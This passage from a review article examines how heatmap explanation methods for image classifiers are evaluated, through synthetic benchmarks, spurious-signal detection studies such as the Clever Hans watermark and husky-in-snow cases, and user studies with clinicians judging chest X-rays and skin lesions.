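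This ranking contradicts some earlier tests. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test and did worse than random in ROAR, but here it does fairly well. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test and did well on BAM, but here it comes last. Arras and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier tests altering the model or the data. That can't explain the disagreement with BAM, which alters neither when it compares two trained networks.

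Object size is probably part of the reason. BAM's objects are a third to a half as large as the scene, while many of the shapes here are tiny. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.09 to 0.29. The network also compares pairs of positions in its last feature map, so averaging the gradients over all positions may lose more information than it does in an ordinary classifier.

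The network could also be working out an object's shape from something outside it, such as its shadow. Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The score for relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and Grad-CAM's stayed at 0.09, so shadows explain little of the credit assigned outside the object.

But the benchmark can't test whether a map shows which property of an object the network used. The correct map highlights the cube's pixels whether the question is about the cube's colour or its shape.

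### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. There are 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 6 of wings and 9 of tail, which allows 2,592 species.

The builder knows from a species' recipe which sets of parts are enough to identify it, but not which set a network has learned to use. If only one species has a certain tail with certain wings, a network can recognise it from those two parts and ignore the beak. Another network might use the beak and feet and be just as accurate.

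Hesse and colleagues therefore redraw the bird without one part and measure how much the logit falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts, so incomplete birds are in-distribution. This solves the fill value problem, but only because they control both the drawing program and the training.

The correctness score for a heatmap compares two rankings of the parts, one by the total attribution on each part and the other by how far the logit falls when that part is removed. Suppose removing the beak lowers the logit by 5, the wings by 3, the tail by 2, the eyes by 1 and the feet by 0. A heatmap that ranks the wings above the beak but otherwise has the right order gets a rank correlation of 0.9. Rescaling the correlation to run from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.95.

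Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion when either of two parts is enough for the prediction. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a simplification and separately measure whether the parts a heatmap marks as important are enough to preserve the prediction.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but not to rank them reliably. The researchers suggest that an attribution map may be too crude a summary of a deep network. BagNet scored highest overall. It classifies small patches almost independently and then adds up the results, so an attribution map suits it unusually well.

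The methods also ranked differently from one network to another, so a method that does well on a benchmark network may not do well on a hospital's classifier.

Hesse and colleagues also used the birds to test whole-image explanations. ProtoPNet, the readable network from Rudin and her colleagues, classifies pictures by matching patches of them to patches of training images. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of these matches. The two patches touched the same part of the bird in only 510 of them, and about a quarter of the test-image patches touched no part at all. A person who sees a beak matched with a tail learns little from the match, even though the network uses it.

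### Why better location isn't better faithfulness

Real photographs contain no planted evidence, so researchers often compare heatmaps with an outline drawn by an expert instead. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) that a heatmap can match such an outline better without being more faithful to the model.

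They trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart in MRI scans. Some of the networks had an extra training penalty, which required that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The tests gave mixed results:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of credit inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
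| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both location scores improved, but of the three removal tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study covers one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed. The penalty also changes the network, so the maps may have moved because the network now uses different evidence.

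The argument is sound even if these figures are weak. Earlier work on the same scans found that a model can predict the type of tumour from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, without using the tumour itself. The ordinary networks classified pituitary tumours correctly 94.9% of the time, but the map's brightest point was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of those scans. The map could be bad, or it could be a good map of a network that uses the surrounding anatomy, and we can't determine which by comparing it with the tumour's outline. The same kind of score is more informative for the pictures of coloured shapes because their background is empty.

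### Watermarks and snow

Matching an outline drawn by a doctor may even be the wrong goal for someone looking for faults in a model. Samek and colleagues point out that medical images contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, and that a model trained on limited data may learn to rely on them. They hope explanations will reveal this before anyone is harmed.

In the best-known success, explanations revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, drew relevance propagation maps for a classifier trained on a standard photograph collection. For many horse pictures, the map was brightest over a line of text in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this text, which named their source. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier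 no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier called the car a horse.

The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Accuracy on test photographs had not exposed the fault, because those photographs had the same watermarks. The heatmaps suggested the cause, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that an unusual strategy shows up as a separate group without anyone having to check thousands of maps by eye.

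Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice such a fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

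| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but the same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow. The fault was also ideal for a region map, because the viewer only needs to know whether the evidence is on the animal or behind it. The watermark is similarly well suited, because it is easy to recognise once a map highlights it.

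### Faults that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the fault might be. They planted misleading signals in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept directions and rankings of training images.

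None of the explanation methods tested was effective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap would fail here because blur isn't an object with a position. A concept method would find the blur only if someone thought to collect blurred pictures.

The attribution methods also produced false positives, suggesting that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't. A bright patch over a watermark is therefore a reason to remove the watermark and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it isn't enough to show that the model relies on the watermark.

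*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a measure that can compare every type of explanation. Its subtitle is more hopeful, saying that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because an explanation can contain signs of the fault that a person looking at it would miss.

Successful demonstrations often involve a signal that the researchers already knew about. For example, Bacha and George's maps on training images revealed a red square that the researchers had added. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model doesn't know the signal in advance and has to pick out the one suspicious region among many odd ones.

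### Can people predict the model better?

If a heatmap helps people understand a model, they should be able to predict its answer for a new image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 participants. They studied images with the model's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap, then predicted the model's answers for new images.

The experiment had three tasks. In one, a biased model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, a model sorted leaves in a way that lay people didn't know. In the third, participants had to anticipate a model's mistakes on ImageNet photographs of two kinds of fox. Heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves, some methods more than others, but none helped with the foxes.

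This pattern fits the difference between knowing which part of an image a model uses and knowing what it detects there. Knowing that the model uses the background is enough to predict its answer for a husky in snow, but knowing that it uses the face of both foxes wouldn't help. The standard faithfulness scores also poorly predicted which heatmaps would help people.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, gave 320 lay participants and 11 experts a more practical task. Participants saw a photograph and the model's label, and had to accept or reject the label. Some also saw a heatmap, while others saw the most similar training photographs.

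Heatmaps were no more effective overall than the similar photographs. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the model alone. We might expect this, because a heatmap that highlights the head could fit either breed, while a photograph of the predicted breed gives the viewer something to compare the dog with.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

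*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations make people too trusting. Nearly 1,000 participants judged explanations from Grad-CAM, which is purely post hoc, and from BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which build the explanation into the network.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations were somewhat informative, but far less than participants' confidence in them suggested.

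The results were similar for readable networks and Grad-CAM, so building the explanation into the model doesn't prevent misplaced trust. Participants also judged that many of the patches ProtoPNet matched didn't look alike, which agrees with Hesse and colleagues' measurements on their artificial birds.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

Heatmaps might serve doctors better than lay participants, because doctors know more about what an image should show. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. The researchers also asked other radiologists to mark the same X-rays, to find out how closely experts agree.

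Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap for Grad-CAM was largest on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. Its maps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident. Arras and colleagues found the same tendency with coloured shapes. For relevance propagation, the share of credit on the right object rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when they kept only the most confident answers.

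As with the brain scans, this test measures location rather than faithfulness. But a doctor who uses a misplaced map as a guide to the disease will be misled even if the map is faithful to the model. Poolpol and colleagues warn against confusing location with faithfulness. In their malignant example, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, although the methods that produced the maps differed widely in the removal tests.

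### Do explanations improve diagnosis?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians received some advice from a reasonable model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was over 80. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

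Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The advice changed this as follows:

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased advice harmed the clinicians' diagnoses far more than good advice helped them, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. The heatmaps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease. Clinicians could have taken this as a sign to ignore the advice, but few seem to have done so. The study was a survey with written cases, and clinicians in a real hospital might be more careful or busier.

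Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared two ways of explaining advice about chest X-rays. Some of the 220 physicians saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray, and others saw how the case compared with examples from other patients. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct answer 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the examples. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the area helped physicians follow good advice, perhaps because they could check it at once, but neither explanation protected them from bad advice.

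Adding named concepts to an explanation doesn't necessarily improve users' accuracy either. *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that names the features behind its diagnosis and marks them on the skin lesion. Among 116 clinicians, average accuracy rose from about 66% to 72% with the system's diagnosis alone. Adding the explanations raised it to about 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the explanations made the clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. They also trusted the system more when its reasons resembled their own.

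More trust is good if the system is usually right and doctors can tell when it's wrong, but the chest X-ray experiments suggest that they often can't. Doctors may also find an explanation hardest to question when it resembles their own reasoning, even if the model reached its answer in another way.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. It has *causal validity* if changing what it highlights changes the prediction, and *causability* if it helps a pathologist form a medically sensible understanding. A heatmap that correctly shows a model relying on the edge of a slide has causal validity but lacks causability. They think clinical trust requires both.

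Innani and colleagues also report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, considered how to assess AI tests for cancer. The panel classed reliable reference data, performance and the ability to generalise as essential, but explainability only as recommended. This reflects the view that clinical trials can justify using a reproducible tool without an explanation of every prediction. Innani and colleagues don't think explainability is always necessary, but they value it early in a tool's adoption, in high-stakes decisions and in regulatory review.
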